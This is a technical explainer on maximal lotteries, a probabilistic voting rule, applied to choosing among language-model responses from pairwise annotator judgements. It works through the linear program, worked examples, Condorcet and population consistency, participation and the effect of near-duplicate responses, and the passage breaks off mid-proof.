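# Maximal lotteries and near-duplicate responses: which voting axioms hold for open-ended text

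## How to compute a maximal lottery from pairwise judgements

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over a set of alternatives that no single alternative or other distribution beats in an expected majority vote. It began as a voting rule in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers now also apply it to language models, because developers train and rank these models largely on comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed maximal lotteries over whole models from the votes on LMArena, a public leaderboard. The same calculation works when the alternatives are single texts.

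### From judgements to margins

For a fixed prompt, the candidates are responses, each a complete text that a model could give. The voters are annotators, who judge which of two responses is better. The agenda is the finite set of responses from which the rule chooses, and the profile is the full record of how every annotator ranks them.

For each pair of responses, the rule uses only the majority margin M(x,y), which is the share of annotators who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. The margin lies between -1 and 1. For example, if 60% prefer x and 40% prefer y, it is 0.2. Since M(y,x) = -M(x,y) and M(x,x) = 0, the matrix of margins is skew-symmetric.

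Developers rarely have full rankings because an annotator usually sees only a few pairs. Khalaf and colleagues therefore estimate each margin from counts. They subtract x's losses to y from its wins over y, then divide by the number of comparisons between the two. If nobody compared a pair, they enter zero. This treats missing evidence as an exact tie, so an analyst with a sparse table should know how many of its zeros come from missing comparisons. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the rule works even when an annotator's own preferences are incomplete or cyclic.

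### Why a majority cycle calls for a lottery

Suppose the prompt is "Should I tell my manager that I am looking for another job?" Response *a* advises silence until there is a signed offer. Response *b* advises telling the manager now. Response *c* sets out the considerations on each side and recommends nothing. Five annotators read all three:

- Two want firm advice and lean towards caution. They rank *a*, *b*, *c*.
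- Two value openness and dislike the advice to keep quiet. They rank *b*, *c*, *a*.
- One prefers to see the considerations, and failing that the cautious advice. This annotator ranks *c*, *a*, *b*.

Three of the five prefer *a* to *b*, four prefer *b* to *c*, and three prefer *c* to *a*. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which would be a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons. Whichever response a rule selects, a majority of annotators prefers the same alternative to it. In *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use chance, Brandt (2017) traces several central impossibility theorems of social choice to this paradox.

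The simplest case in which any single winner is arbitrary is two annotators who rank two responses in opposite orders. A rule that names one winner must favour either one annotator or one response, and so violates one of two basic fairness conditions, which Brandt calls anonymity and neutrality. The same problem arises in a perfectly balanced cycle, with one annotator for each of the three rankings above, because nothing in the profile distinguishes the three responses.

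The profile with five annotators is less symmetric, and some deterministic rules do return a winner. The Borda score, a response's average rate of winning against the others in the agenda, is 3/5 for *b*, 1/2 for *a* and 2/5 for *c*. Borda's rule therefore selects *b*, although three of the five annotators prefer *a* to *b*. Counting first places leaves *a* and *b* tied. Different rules override different majorities, and nothing in the profile determines which majority should be overridden.

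In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen call the absence of a Condorcet winner a "generalized tie" and argue for breaking it at random. They point out that for any deterministic rule, there is another rule whose outcomes voters prefer on average, but that this isn't true of some randomised rules. Roger Myerson and William Riker object that a lottery makes the outcome depend on factors unrelated to the voters' preferences. Rivest and Shen answer that randomised rules can carry out the voters' will better than deterministic ones.

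Their answer holds before the draw, but once the draw has produced *b*, three annotators still wish it had produced *a*. Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and suggest them for decisions that recur often, such as choosing the next song on an internet radio station. A model that answers the same prompt for thousands of users is closer to the radio station than to the election.

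### The definition and the linear program

A lottery *p* assigns a probability p(x) to every response x in the agenda. To compare it with another lottery *q*, draw one response from each, independently, and take the margin between the two. The average over all such draws is the expected majority margin:

M(p,q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) · q(y) · M(x,y)

A lottery *p* is maximal if M(p,q) ≥ 0 for every lottery *q*. Fishburn described such a lottery as "socially as preferred as every other lottery" in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). Khalaf and colleagues restate the condition as a win rate. The chance that a random annotator prefers the draw from *p* to the draw from *q* is ½ + ½M(p,q), so a maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any other lottery.

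The definition has an equivalent in game theory. Two players name responses x and y without seeing each other's choice, and the second player pays the first the margin M(x,y). The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both have the same options on the same terms. A lottery over responses is a mixed strategy in this game, and the maximal lotteries are exactly the optimal mixed strategies, those with the highest possible expected payoff against a worst-case opponent. In Rivest and Shen's version, the players are two voting rules, and each scores one point for every voter who prefers its winner.

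Every finite agenda has a maximal lottery because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem says that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value, which is an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second player can keep the first from exceeding. In a symmetric game, any lottery that guarantees a payoff for one player guarantees the same payoff for the other, so the value is zero. Some lottery therefore guarantees an average payoff of at least zero against every opponent, and that lottery is maximal. A single response with this property may not exist, as the cycle shows.

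To find the lottery, it is enough to test it against single responses. The margin against a mixed opponent is a weighted average of the margins against the responses in the mixture, so a lottery that loses to no response loses to no mixture of them either. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise v

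subject to Σₓ p(x) · M(x,y) ≥ v for every response y in the agenda,

Σₓ p(x) = 1, and p(x) ≥ 0 for every response x.

Here v is the lottery's smallest margin against any response. An agenda of m responses gives m + 1 unknowns and m inequalities of the first kind. The maximum v is always zero, so if a solver returns a clearly different value, the matrix contains a mistake, most often a pair whose two entries do not sum to zero. An analyst can also set v to zero and use the solver to find any *p* that satisfies the constraints.

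*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses voting rules to compare AI agents, states that an exact solution can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. Collecting the judgements takes more effort, because an agenda of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs and each pair needs enough annotators to estimate its margin.

### The example in full

For the question about the manager, each entry below is the number of the five annotators who prefer the row response minus the number who prefer the column response.

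| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| *b* | -1 | 0 | 3 |
| *c* | 1 | -3 | 0 |

Dividing every entry by five would turn the margins into shares without changing the solution. The division does matter when pairs have different numbers of judgements. A lead of ten votes is a margin of 0.5 if 20 people compared the pair and 0.01 if 1,000 did.

With v set to zero, the program contains one inequality for each opponent:

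- Against *a*: p(c) - p(b) ≥ 0, so p(c) is at least p(b).
- Against *b*: p(a) - 3p(c) ≥ 0, so p(a) is at least 3p(c).
- Against *c*: 3p(b) - p(a) ≥ 0, so 3p(b) is at least p(a).

Together the constraints give 3p(b) ≥ p(a) ≥ 3p(c) ≥ 3p(b). The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so every inequality in it must be an equality. Hence p(b) = p(c) and p(a) = 3p(b). Since the probabilities add up to one, the only lottery that satisfies the constraints puts 3/5 on *a*, 1/5 on *b* and 1/5 on *c*.

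The check against each opponent takes one line:

- Against *a*: 3/5 · 0 + 1/5 · (-1) + 1/5 · 1 = 0.
- Against *b*: 3/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 0 + 1/5 · (-3) = 0.
- Against *c*: 3/5 · (-1) + 1/5 · 3 + 1/5 · 0 = 0.

The lottery ties with every response and therefore with every mixture. Other plausible lotteries lose to at least one response. A lottery that gives the three responses equal chances loses to *b* by two thirds of a vote on average. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and takes that person's favourite, gives the responses chances of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and loses to both *a* and *b* by a fifth of a vote.

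Response *b* receives only 1/5 despite having the best Borda score. That score comes largely from its lopsided win over *c*, which in a maximal lottery raises the probability of *a*. The lottery can give *c* only a little probability, since otherwise *b* would beat the lottery on average, and it must give *a* enough to offset *c*'s losses to *b*. In any cycle of three, each response receives probability in proportion to the margin between the other two.

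An uncomfortable consequence, which Rivest and Shen note, is that an annotator can lower a response's probability by ranking it higher. For example, suppose that of seven annotators, two rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, two rank *c*, *a*, *b*, and one ranks *b*, *a*, *c*. The vote differences are again 1, 3 and 1, and *a* again receives 3/5. If the last annotator then moves *a* to the top, the lead of *a* over *b* grows from 1 to 3, and the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* become 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. The new vote for *a* weakens *b*, the only response that beats *c*, so probability shifts from *a* to *c*.

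The probabilities are therefore a poor measure of quality. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (2025) nevertheless uses them to rank items, in decreasing order of probability. Every response with zero probability then ties for last place, whether it lost narrowly or lost to every other response.

Rivest and Shen also tried a deterministic variant that always selects the response with the highest probability. This variant loses the lottery's guarantee. In the example, it would always select *a*, which loses to *c* by three votes to two. In 10,000 simulated elections with five candidates and 100 voters, the variant and the lottery performed almost equally well on average. The lottery beat Borda's rule by about a quarter of a vote per election, and counting first places by about three votes. Using the lottery protects against the worst opponent,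 but is unlikely to improve the typical comparison by much.

### When there is more than one maximal lottery

Any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also maximal, so a profile has either exactly one or infinitely many. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997) proved in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that there is exactly one whenever all the payoffs off the diagonal are odd integers. An odd number of annotators with strict rankings satisfies this condition, because the vote margin between any two responses is then odd.

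The result extends to judgements on separate pairs. If every pair has an odd number of verdicts and no verdict is a draw, each margin is one odd number divided by another. Multiplying the whole matrix by a common odd denominator then makes every margin an odd integer without changing the lottery. A team can therefore avoid the problem by collecting three or five verdicts on every pair and allowing no draws.

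With an even number of annotators, ties are more common than the phrase "almost always unique" in the literature suggests. Brandl and colleagues use the phrase to mean that an arbitrarily small change to the profile removes the ambiguity, and Brandt adds that the proportion of ambiguous profiles goes to zero as the number of annotators grows. In Rivest and Shen's simulation with 100 voters, only 77.1% of the elections had a unique solution.

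Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give a small example in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* with an odd number of voters, one of whom is indifferent between two alternatives. The majority prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, each by one vote, while *a* and *c* tie. Every lottery that gives *a* at least half the probability and *c* the rest is then maximal. A linear programming solver will return one of these lotteries without indicating that there are others, and which one it returns may depend on the order in which the analyst listed the responses.

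Rivest and Shen propose choosing the maximal lottery with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This lottery is always unique, and standard software finds it easily. Here it gives *a* and *c* probability one half each. The choice treats the responses symmetrically, but it is a convention added to the rule, and it gives *c* as much weight as *a* even though *c* loses to *b* and *a* loses to nothing. Reporting the range of maximal lotteries alongside the chosen one takes little extra work.

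Uniqueness also limits how many responses share the probability. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that a unique optimal strategy always puts positive probability on an odd number of options. If the margins were drawn at random, without any pattern, every odd-sized set of responses would be equally likely to receive that probability, and the lottery would on average spread over half the agenda. Voters' rankings produce far more concentrated lotteries. In simulations by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, under assumptions they considered reasonable, the average number of alternatives with positive probability stayed below four for agendas of up to 21. Those assumptions concerned elections, so the figure needs checking before it is applied to a pool of machine-generated texts.

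### Size of the majority or only its direction

Some versions of the rule ignore the size of each majority by replacing every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with -1, then solving the same game. In the example, all three majorities become equal, and the lottery changes from 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 to 1/3 each. More generally, an analyst can apply any function that preserves order and sign to the vote differences. Cubing them turns the 3 into 27 and raises the probability of *a* to 27/29.

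The choice of version can matter much more than this. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker report that Dutta and Laslier found a case in which every alternative given positive probability by one of the two main versions gets zero from the other. The version that uses only directions needs less data, since it requires only the winner of each pair, but it can select a lottery when all the annotators would prefer another. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that only the version with margins rules this out for every profile. They construct a profile of five voters and nine alternatives in which the direction-only lottery gives each alternative probability 1/9, but all five voters would prefer to move the probability of three alternatives to three others, however strongly each voter feels about the differences.

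Data preparation sometimes determines which version of the lottery can be computed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that many prominent developers reduce the verdicts on each pair to a single label by majority vote and discard the rest as noise. An analyst can compute only the direction-only lottery from such labels. Readers of a claim about "the maximal lottery" of a dataset should first check which matrix it was computed from, because the axioms of Brandl and colleagues single out the version with margins.

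### Origin of the idea

Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, in the direction-only form. Fishburn discovered them independently and published the first detailed study in 1984, using a definition that covers both versions. He also showed that the procedure always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists, and never selects an alternative if there is another that every voter prefers to it.

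Researchers in several fields later arrived at the same rule: Felsenthal and Machover in political science (1992), Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in economics (1993), Fisher and Ryan in mathematics (1995), and Rivest and Shen in computer science (2010). Rivest and Shen presented their method as a special case of Fishburn's and recommended it for practical use. Felsenthal and Machover thought the lottery perfectly fair but doubted whether a society would accept so much reliance on chance.

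Maximal lotteries have several names because they were discovered repeatedly. Machine learning researchers often call a maximal lottery a "von Neumann winner", and economists call the set of alternatives with positive probability the "bipartisan set" or "essential set".

### One answer in ten wordings

In all of this work, the alternatives are listed before the voting starts, and they are clearly distinct, like the candidates on a ballot. With open-ended text, a developer samples the alternatives from a model. Halpern and colleagues point out that these samples tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each in many versions that differ in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of each answer depends as much on the sampling and filtering as on anyone's preferences.

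Suppose the model answers the question about the manager with *a* once, *c* once, and *b*, the advice to tell the manager now, in ten different wordings. The agenda now has twelve responses instead of three, and 45 of its 66 pairs compare one wording of *b* with another. The person who asked the question still has three possible answers to choose from, but the linear program has to determine twelve probabilities, and none of its constraints indicates that ten of the responses give the same advice.

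## How to check for Condorcet consistency and population consistency

An axiom in social choice theory is a condition that a voting rule must meet on every profile. Condorcet consistency and population consistency are two of the axioms that single out maximal lotteries. Both concern the annotators rather than the wordings, so an analyst can check them on the twelve-response agenda without first deciding which responses give the same advice. Condorcet consistency applies when one response beats every other, and population consistency when two groups of annotators accept the same lottery.

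### A response that beats every rival

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it gives response x probability 1 whenever M(x,y) > 0 for every other response y in the agenda.

To see that maximal lotteries satisfy this, suppose that 51% of annotators prefer x to each of its rivals, so that every margin in its favour is 0.02. Take any lottery *p* that gives x less than the full probability. It places 1 - p(x) on the rivals, each of which loses to x by 0.02, so

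M(p,x) = -0.02 · (1 - p(x)) < 0.

This lottery loses to x, so it is not maximal. The lottery that always selects x loses to no other lottery, so it is the only maximal one. The argument works for any positive margins.

Conversely, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that x is the unique maximal lottery only if it strictly beats every rival. If x tied with some of them, a small amount of probability could move from x to a suitable mixture of the tied responses, and the resulting lottery would still not lose to any response.

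The test on a margin matrix needs no solver. For each response, find the smallest entry in its row, leaving out the diagonal:

- If one row has a positive minimum, that response is the Condorcet winner and must receive probability 1.
- If the largest row minimum is zero, that response on its own is a maximal lottery, but there are others.
- If every row contains a negative entry, every maximal lottery spreads its probability over several responses.

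*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful test matrix with four responses. The fourth response beats the others with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, while the other three beat one another in a cycle. The smallest margin in the fourth response's row is 0.02, so the lottery gives it probability 1, and the cycle has no effect. Without the fourth response, the lottery would give the other three probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

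If the full matrix has a Condorcet winner, a program that doesn't give it probability 1 is computing a different rule or contains an error. The data also need checking, because it is hard to tell which response is really ahead when the margin is small. With 100 judgements on a pair, the standard error of a 51% share is five percentage points. About 10,000 judgements are needed to put 51% two standard errors from an even split. With fewer, a reported Condorcet winner with narrow majorities may have received probability 1 by chance.

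### The case for the majority and the case for a share

With two responses, a maximal lottery always selects the one that more than half the annotators prefer. Random dictatorship selects each response with probability equal to its share of first-place votes. If 51 of 100 annotators prefer the cautious advice *a* to the open advice *b*, the maximal lottery always selects *a*, while random dictatorship selects *b* 49% of the time. If two annotators switched from *a* to *b*, the maximal lottery would always select *b*, while random dictatorship would select *b* 51% of the time.

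The usual argument for the majority is that it satisfies more people. Brandl and colleagues cite Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977), who found that with two alternatives, majority rule gives voters more expected satisfaction than the proportional lottery. The size of the advantage depends on the size of the majority. If users have the same preferences as the annotators and the majority is five sixths, always giving *a* matches 83% of users with the response they prefer, and random dictatorship matches 72%. With a majority of 51%, the figures are 51% and 50.02%. The case for random dictatorship is therefore strongest when the majority is narrow, because it then lowers overall satisfaction by less than one percentage point while raising the minority's chance of its preferred response from zero to 49%.

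This objection is stronger when the choice is repeated. A lottery's outcomes even out over many draws, but a Condorcet winner is chosen every time, so the same minority always gets the response it likes less. Condorcet consistency also does not depend on how low the minority ranks the winner. If 51 annotators rank x, y, z and 49 rank y, z, x, then x receives probability 1 although almost half the annotators rank it last. Borda's rule would select y, which everyone ranks first or second.

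Random dictatorship has a corresponding weakness, because it ignores everything below first place. In the question about the manager, suppose two annotators rank *a*, *c*, *b*, two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. Response *c*, which sets out the considerations on each side, beats both kinds of firm advice by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always selects it. Nobody ranks it last. Random dictatorship selects *c* a fifth of the time, and otherwise gives advice that at least two of the five annotators consider the worst available. It also gives some probability to any response that even one annotator ranks first, including a bad response ranked first by mistake.

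Random dictatorship protects against misreporting better than maximal lotteries do. Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that it is the only rule of this kind that gives no annotator a reason to misreport and never selects a response when everyone prefers another. As Brandl and colleagues note, a single annotator also can't manipulate maximal lotteries when a strict Condorcet winner exists. The incentive to misreport arises when majority preferences form a cycle.

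*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) requires a model to output the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there is none, it requires a mixture of responses, because it takes the lack of a winner to mean that people's preferences are diverse. This is a poor test of diversity, since annotators who split 51 to 49 over two responses are hardly less diverse than annotators whose majorities form a cycle.

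A mixture also doesn't guarantee each minority a probability in proportion to its size. In the five-annotator cycle that gave 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, two annotators ranked response *b* first and only one ranked *c* first, yet both responses received 1/5. A developer who wants probabilities to match group sizes needs random dictatorship or another proportional rule.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

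In elections, a Condorcet winner usually exists. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. Seedig's *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (2015) examined 354 sets of majority comparisons from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and found a Condorcet winner in all but nine.

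In simulations, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, drew preferences from several standard models. In the spatial model, voters and alternatives are random points in a space of issues, and voters prefer alternatives closer to them. Brandl and colleagues report that simulations of this model with 15 voters produced a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. Seedig found that larger electorates produce Condorcet winners more often in this model, but that the number of voters makes little difference when every ranking is equally likely.

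Assuming that every ranking is equally likely gives lower figures, and many researchers consider this assumption unrealistic. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that under this assumption, in the limit of many voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every added alternative and tends to zero. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) identifies a distribution of rankings under which the chance is much smaller than when all rankings are equally likely.

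Text differs from elections because there are few voters and many alternatives. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of annotators and let the number of responses grow. In their model, each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, drawing the next response with a chance proportional to a fixed weight. A response with a higher weight tends to rank higher, but the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays bounded. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists still goes to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with m annotators and n responses it shrinks in proportion to

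n^(1 - m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators this is one over the square root of n, so four times as many responses roughly halve the chance. With 15 annotators the exponent is -7/8, and four times as many responses cut the chance to about 30% of its previous value.

None of these models describes a pool of responses sampled from a language model. The spatial model gives fifty alternatives fifty independent positions, but fifty sampled responses may contain only three distinct answers, worded in many ways. The 59% figure is therefore not an estimate for text. Bounded weights are also a strong assumption, because a correct answer to a factual question can beat any number of wrong ones.

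In every model, adding a response to the list can end an existing Condorcet winner's status but cannot turn another existing response into a Condorcet winner, because that response still loses to whatever beat it before. The new response may beat all the others and become the winner. If it beats the old winner but not every other response, the rule moves from a single response to a mixture.

When responses are text, a new one may be a rewording of an existing one. Suppose *a* beats *b* with 51% of the vote, and a developer adds two more wordings of *a* that also beat *b* with 51%. If annotators' small preferences among the three wordings form a cycle, there is no longer a Condorcet winner. The lottery then mixes three responses that give the same advice, and *b* still has zero probability. Mixing preserves only variety of phrasing in this case, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as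 a way of preserving minority preferences.

### Two groups that accept the same lottery

Population consistency concerns two groups of annotators who have ranked the same agenda. If a lottery *p* is maximal for each group separately, it must also be maximal for the two groups together, whatever their relative sizes.

The proof is an average. Let M′ and M″ be the two groups' margin matrices, and let λ be the first group's share of all annotators. The merged matrix is λM′ + (1 - λ)M″, so for every lottery *q*,

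M(p,q) = λM′(p,q) + (1 - λ)M″(p,q) ≥ 0,

because neither term on the right is negative. The same calculation covers approximate agreement. A lottery that loses to no opponent by more than 0.01 in either group loses to none by more than 0.01 in the merged group.

An analyst can run the test in three steps:

1. Compute M′ and M″ over the same list of responses, in the same order.
2. Look for a lottery *p* whose expected margin against every response is at least zero in both matrices. This is the earlier linear program with twice as many constraints. If no such lottery exists, the axiom does not apply to these two groups.
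3. Compute the expected margin of *p* against every response in the merged matrix. None should be negative, apart from rounding error.

If the third step fails, the merged matrix is not an average of the other two with the same weight for every pair. You can test someone else's rule by running it on each group and, where both runs return the same lottery, checking whether that lottery is still among the rule's results for the merged group. Brandl and colleagues show that the version of the rule that cubes the margins violates the axiom in general but satisfies it for agendas of up to three alternatives, so a test on three responses cannot detect the violation.

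Three responses are enough to show that the version using only the direction of each majority fails population consistency. The first group is the five annotators from the original example. In the second group, also of five, two rank *b*, *a*, *c*, two rank *c*, *b*, *a*, and one ranks *a*, *c*, *b*. The table gives the vote differences and then the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* under each version.

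| | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* | Maximal lottery | Direction-only lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second group | -3 | -1 | -1 | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Both groups | -2 | 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The direction-only version returns equal chances for each group separately, but gives *b* all the probability when the groups merge. This violates population consistency, so a developer who keeps only a majority label for each pair loses that guarantee.

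The version with margins passes because the two groups' maximal lotteries differ, and in that case the axiom places no condition on the merged lottery. The merged lottery doesn't even have to lie between the groups' lotteries. Here each group's lottery gives *b* a probability of only 1/5, but the merged lottery gives it probability 1, because *b* beats both *a* and *c* by six votes to four among all ten annotators. The outcome can depend heavily on how many annotators come from each group.

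Two groups rarely have exactly the same mixed lottery, because a small change in any margin usually changes the probabilities. In practice, population consistency applies mainly when both groups have the same Condorcet winner, and in that case its guarantee is useful but unsurprising.

### When two groups cancel each other out

A stronger version of the axiom replaces inclusion with equality. If both groups accept at least one lottery in common, the merged group must accept exactly the lotteries that both groups accept.

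Maximal lotteries do not satisfy this version. A counterexample combines the original five annotators with five who hold exactly the reverse rankings. Every margin changes sign in the second group, but the probabilities in a cycle of three depend only on the sizes of the margins. Both groups therefore have the unique maximal lottery 3/5, 1/5, 1/5. In the merged group every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including one that always selects *c*. The shared lottery is still maximal, as the weaker axiom requires, but it is no longer unique.

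Brandl and colleagues consider the strong version demanding, but note that it coincides with the weak one whenever the merged group has a unique maximal lottery. The difference matters mostly for software that must return a single answer. Breaking ties by minimising the sum of squared probabilities would give each response 1/3 in the merged group, although both groups had chosen 3/5, 1/5, 1/5. The third step of the test should therefore check whether the shared lottery satisfies the constraints, not whether the solver returns it.

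### Why annotators have no reason to stay away

Under some voting rules, a voter can get a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly, which researchers call the no-show paradox. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this can happen under every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule. Condorcet consistency also conflicts with population consistency under deterministic rules.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove that maximal lotteries avoid the paradox. Let *p* be a maximal lottery for all annotators, and *p′* one for those who remain after a group leaves. Write V(p,p′) for the expected number of votes for *p* over *p′* minus the number for *p′* over *p*. Subtracting the remaining annotators from the total leaves the group that left:

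V_group(p,p′) = V_all(p,p′) + V_rest(p′,p) ≥ 0.

The first term is not negative because *p* is maximal for everyone, and the second is not negative because *p′* is maximal for those who remain. So the group as a whole likes the result with its votes at least as much as the result without them, though individual members may be worse off. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer also show that, among rules unaffected by duplicating the whole electorate, only those that return maximal lotteries satisfy both Condorcet consistency and this kind of participation.

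The result depends on what it means to prefer one lottery to another. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, states the convention that a person prefers the lottery more likely to produce the better alternative of the two, regardless of how much better it is. Suppose three annotators rank the responses *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *c* > *a*, and *c* > *a* > *b*. Their maximal lottery gives each response probability 1/3. If the first annotator leaves, every lottery over *b* and *c* is maximal for the other two. If they choose *b*, the first annotator is indifferent by this convention between *b* and the three-way lottery, because that lottery is as likely to produce *a* as *c*. But if this annotator values *a* at 1, *b* at 0.9 and *c* at 0, leaving raises the expected value from 0.63 to 0.9.

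Participation also does not guarantee that honesty is an annotator's best strategy. By the same convention, submitting an honest ranking is no worse for the annotator than submitting none, but a false ranking may do better still when majority preferences form a cycle. More practically for a developer, deleting a group's judgements as noise cannot shift the lottery in that group's favour overall, provided that its members ranked the whole agenda.

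### What carries over to sampled responses

A response is a Condorcet winner only relative to an agenda, the set of responses being compared. If a developer samples 20 responses to a prompt and one beats each of the other 19, the axiom guarantees it probability 1 among those 20. But the model might have produced a twenty-first response with better advice, or the same advice with a clearer opening sentence. With 51% of the vote against each of the other 20, that response would take all the probability from the earlier winner. A report that "the Condorcet winner" received probability 1 should state how many responses it faced and how the developer sampled them.

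Population consistency has a stricter requirement that annotation projects often fail to meet, because both groups must judge the same responses. Suppose the first batch of annotators compares *a*, *c* and one wording of *b*, and the second compares *a*, *c* and another wording of *b*. Their lotteries are distributions over different sets, so there is no common lottery for the axiom to preserve. Putting all four texts into one matrix does not help, because nobody has compared the two wordings of *b*, and entering zero for that pair would assume a tie. Treating the two wordings as one response would give both groups the same set of responses, but this assumes that annotators would judge the wordings alike.

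Even with identical agendas, pooling judgements can break the guarantee. If two groups' majorities form the same cycle over *a*, *b* and *c*, with every majority at 55% in the first group and 65% in the second, each group's lottery gives the three responses equal chances. But if the first group supplies 90% of the judgements on *a* against *b*, and the second supplies 90% of those on the other two pairs, the pooled margins are 0.12, 0.28 and 0.28, and the lottery becomes roughly 0.41 for *a*, 0.41 for *b* and 0.18 for *c*. The change comes entirely from which group judged which pair. An analyst can prevent it by computing each group's matrix separately and averaging the two with the same weights for every pair.

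## How to check what copies of a response do to the result

The twelve-response agenda for the question about the manager contains *a* once, *c* once and the advice *b* in ten wordings. Under some voting rules, the ten wordings would split votes, and under others they would raise or lower the scores of unrelated responses. A maximal lottery gives an answer the same total probability however many copies of it the agenda contains, but only if the copies meet an exact condition on the annotators' rankings.

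### What counts as a copy

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with Tideman's own election as class treasurer at age 12. His opponent was a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each friend's supporters ranked the other friend second, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

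Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the set between two of them or tied with any of them. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, call such a set a component. For text, a component is a set of responses that every annotator ranks next to each other. Annotators may disagree about the order inside the set, but if one annotator ranks *c* between two wordings of *b*, those two wordings are not a component.

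An analyst with full rankings can check this for each annotator. An analyst with only a margin matrix can check whether all members of the set have the same margin against each response outside it. Equal margins are a weaker condition, because two annotators can rank *c* between the same two wordings in opposite orders, and their rankings then cancel out in the margins. But maximal lotteries depend only on margins, so equal margins are enough for the results below.

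*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser definition, under which two responses are clones if the same majorities favour or oppose both. This is enough for the direction-only lottery but not for the version with margins, because one wording may win with 51% of the vote where the other wins with 80%.

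### Two conditions on a voting rule

Removing all but one member *b* of a component B from an agenda gives a reduced agenda. A rule satisfies cloning consistency if every response outside B has the same probability in both agendas. Because the probabilities sum to one, the members of B then have the same total probability in the full agenda as *b* has in the reduced one. Tideman proposed this condition for rules that select winners and called it "independence of clones".

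Composition consistency, which Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, introduced, also fixes the division inside the component. Let *p′* be the rule's lottery for the reduced agenda, and *r* its lottery when B is the whole agenda. The lottery *p* for the full agenda must then be

p(x) = p′(x) for every response x outside B,

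p(x) = p′(b) · r(x) for every response x in B.

If the rule accepts several lotteries, it must accept for the full agenda exactly those that combine an accepted *p′* with an accepted *r*. Composition consistency implies cloning consistency, because the first line of the formula does not involve *r*.

To test a rule on a particular component, an analyst can:

1. Run the rule on the reduced agenda to obtain *p′*.
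2. Run it on the component alone to obtain *r*.
3. Combine the two with the formula and compare the result with the rule's lottery for the full agenda.

If a probability outside the component differs, the rule violates cloning consistency. If only the division inside differs, it violates composition consistency alone.

Published summaries sometimes overstate these axioms. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies maximal lotteries to AI agents and concludes that adding "duplicate or closely related variants" of one agent leaves the probabilities of unrelated agents unchanged. The axiom covers duplicates, but it covers related variants only if they form an exact component. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original.

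### Why maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions

Brandl and colleagues prove the result with block matrices. Testing the lottery against one response at a time gives a shorter proof. This test is sufficient for the reason given with the linear program.

Suppose *p′* is maximal for the reduced agenda and *r* is maximal for the component, and combine them into *p*. There are two cases to check:

- Against a response y outside B, every member of B has the same margin. The division inside B therefore makes no difference, and M(p,y) = M(p′,y) ≥ 0.
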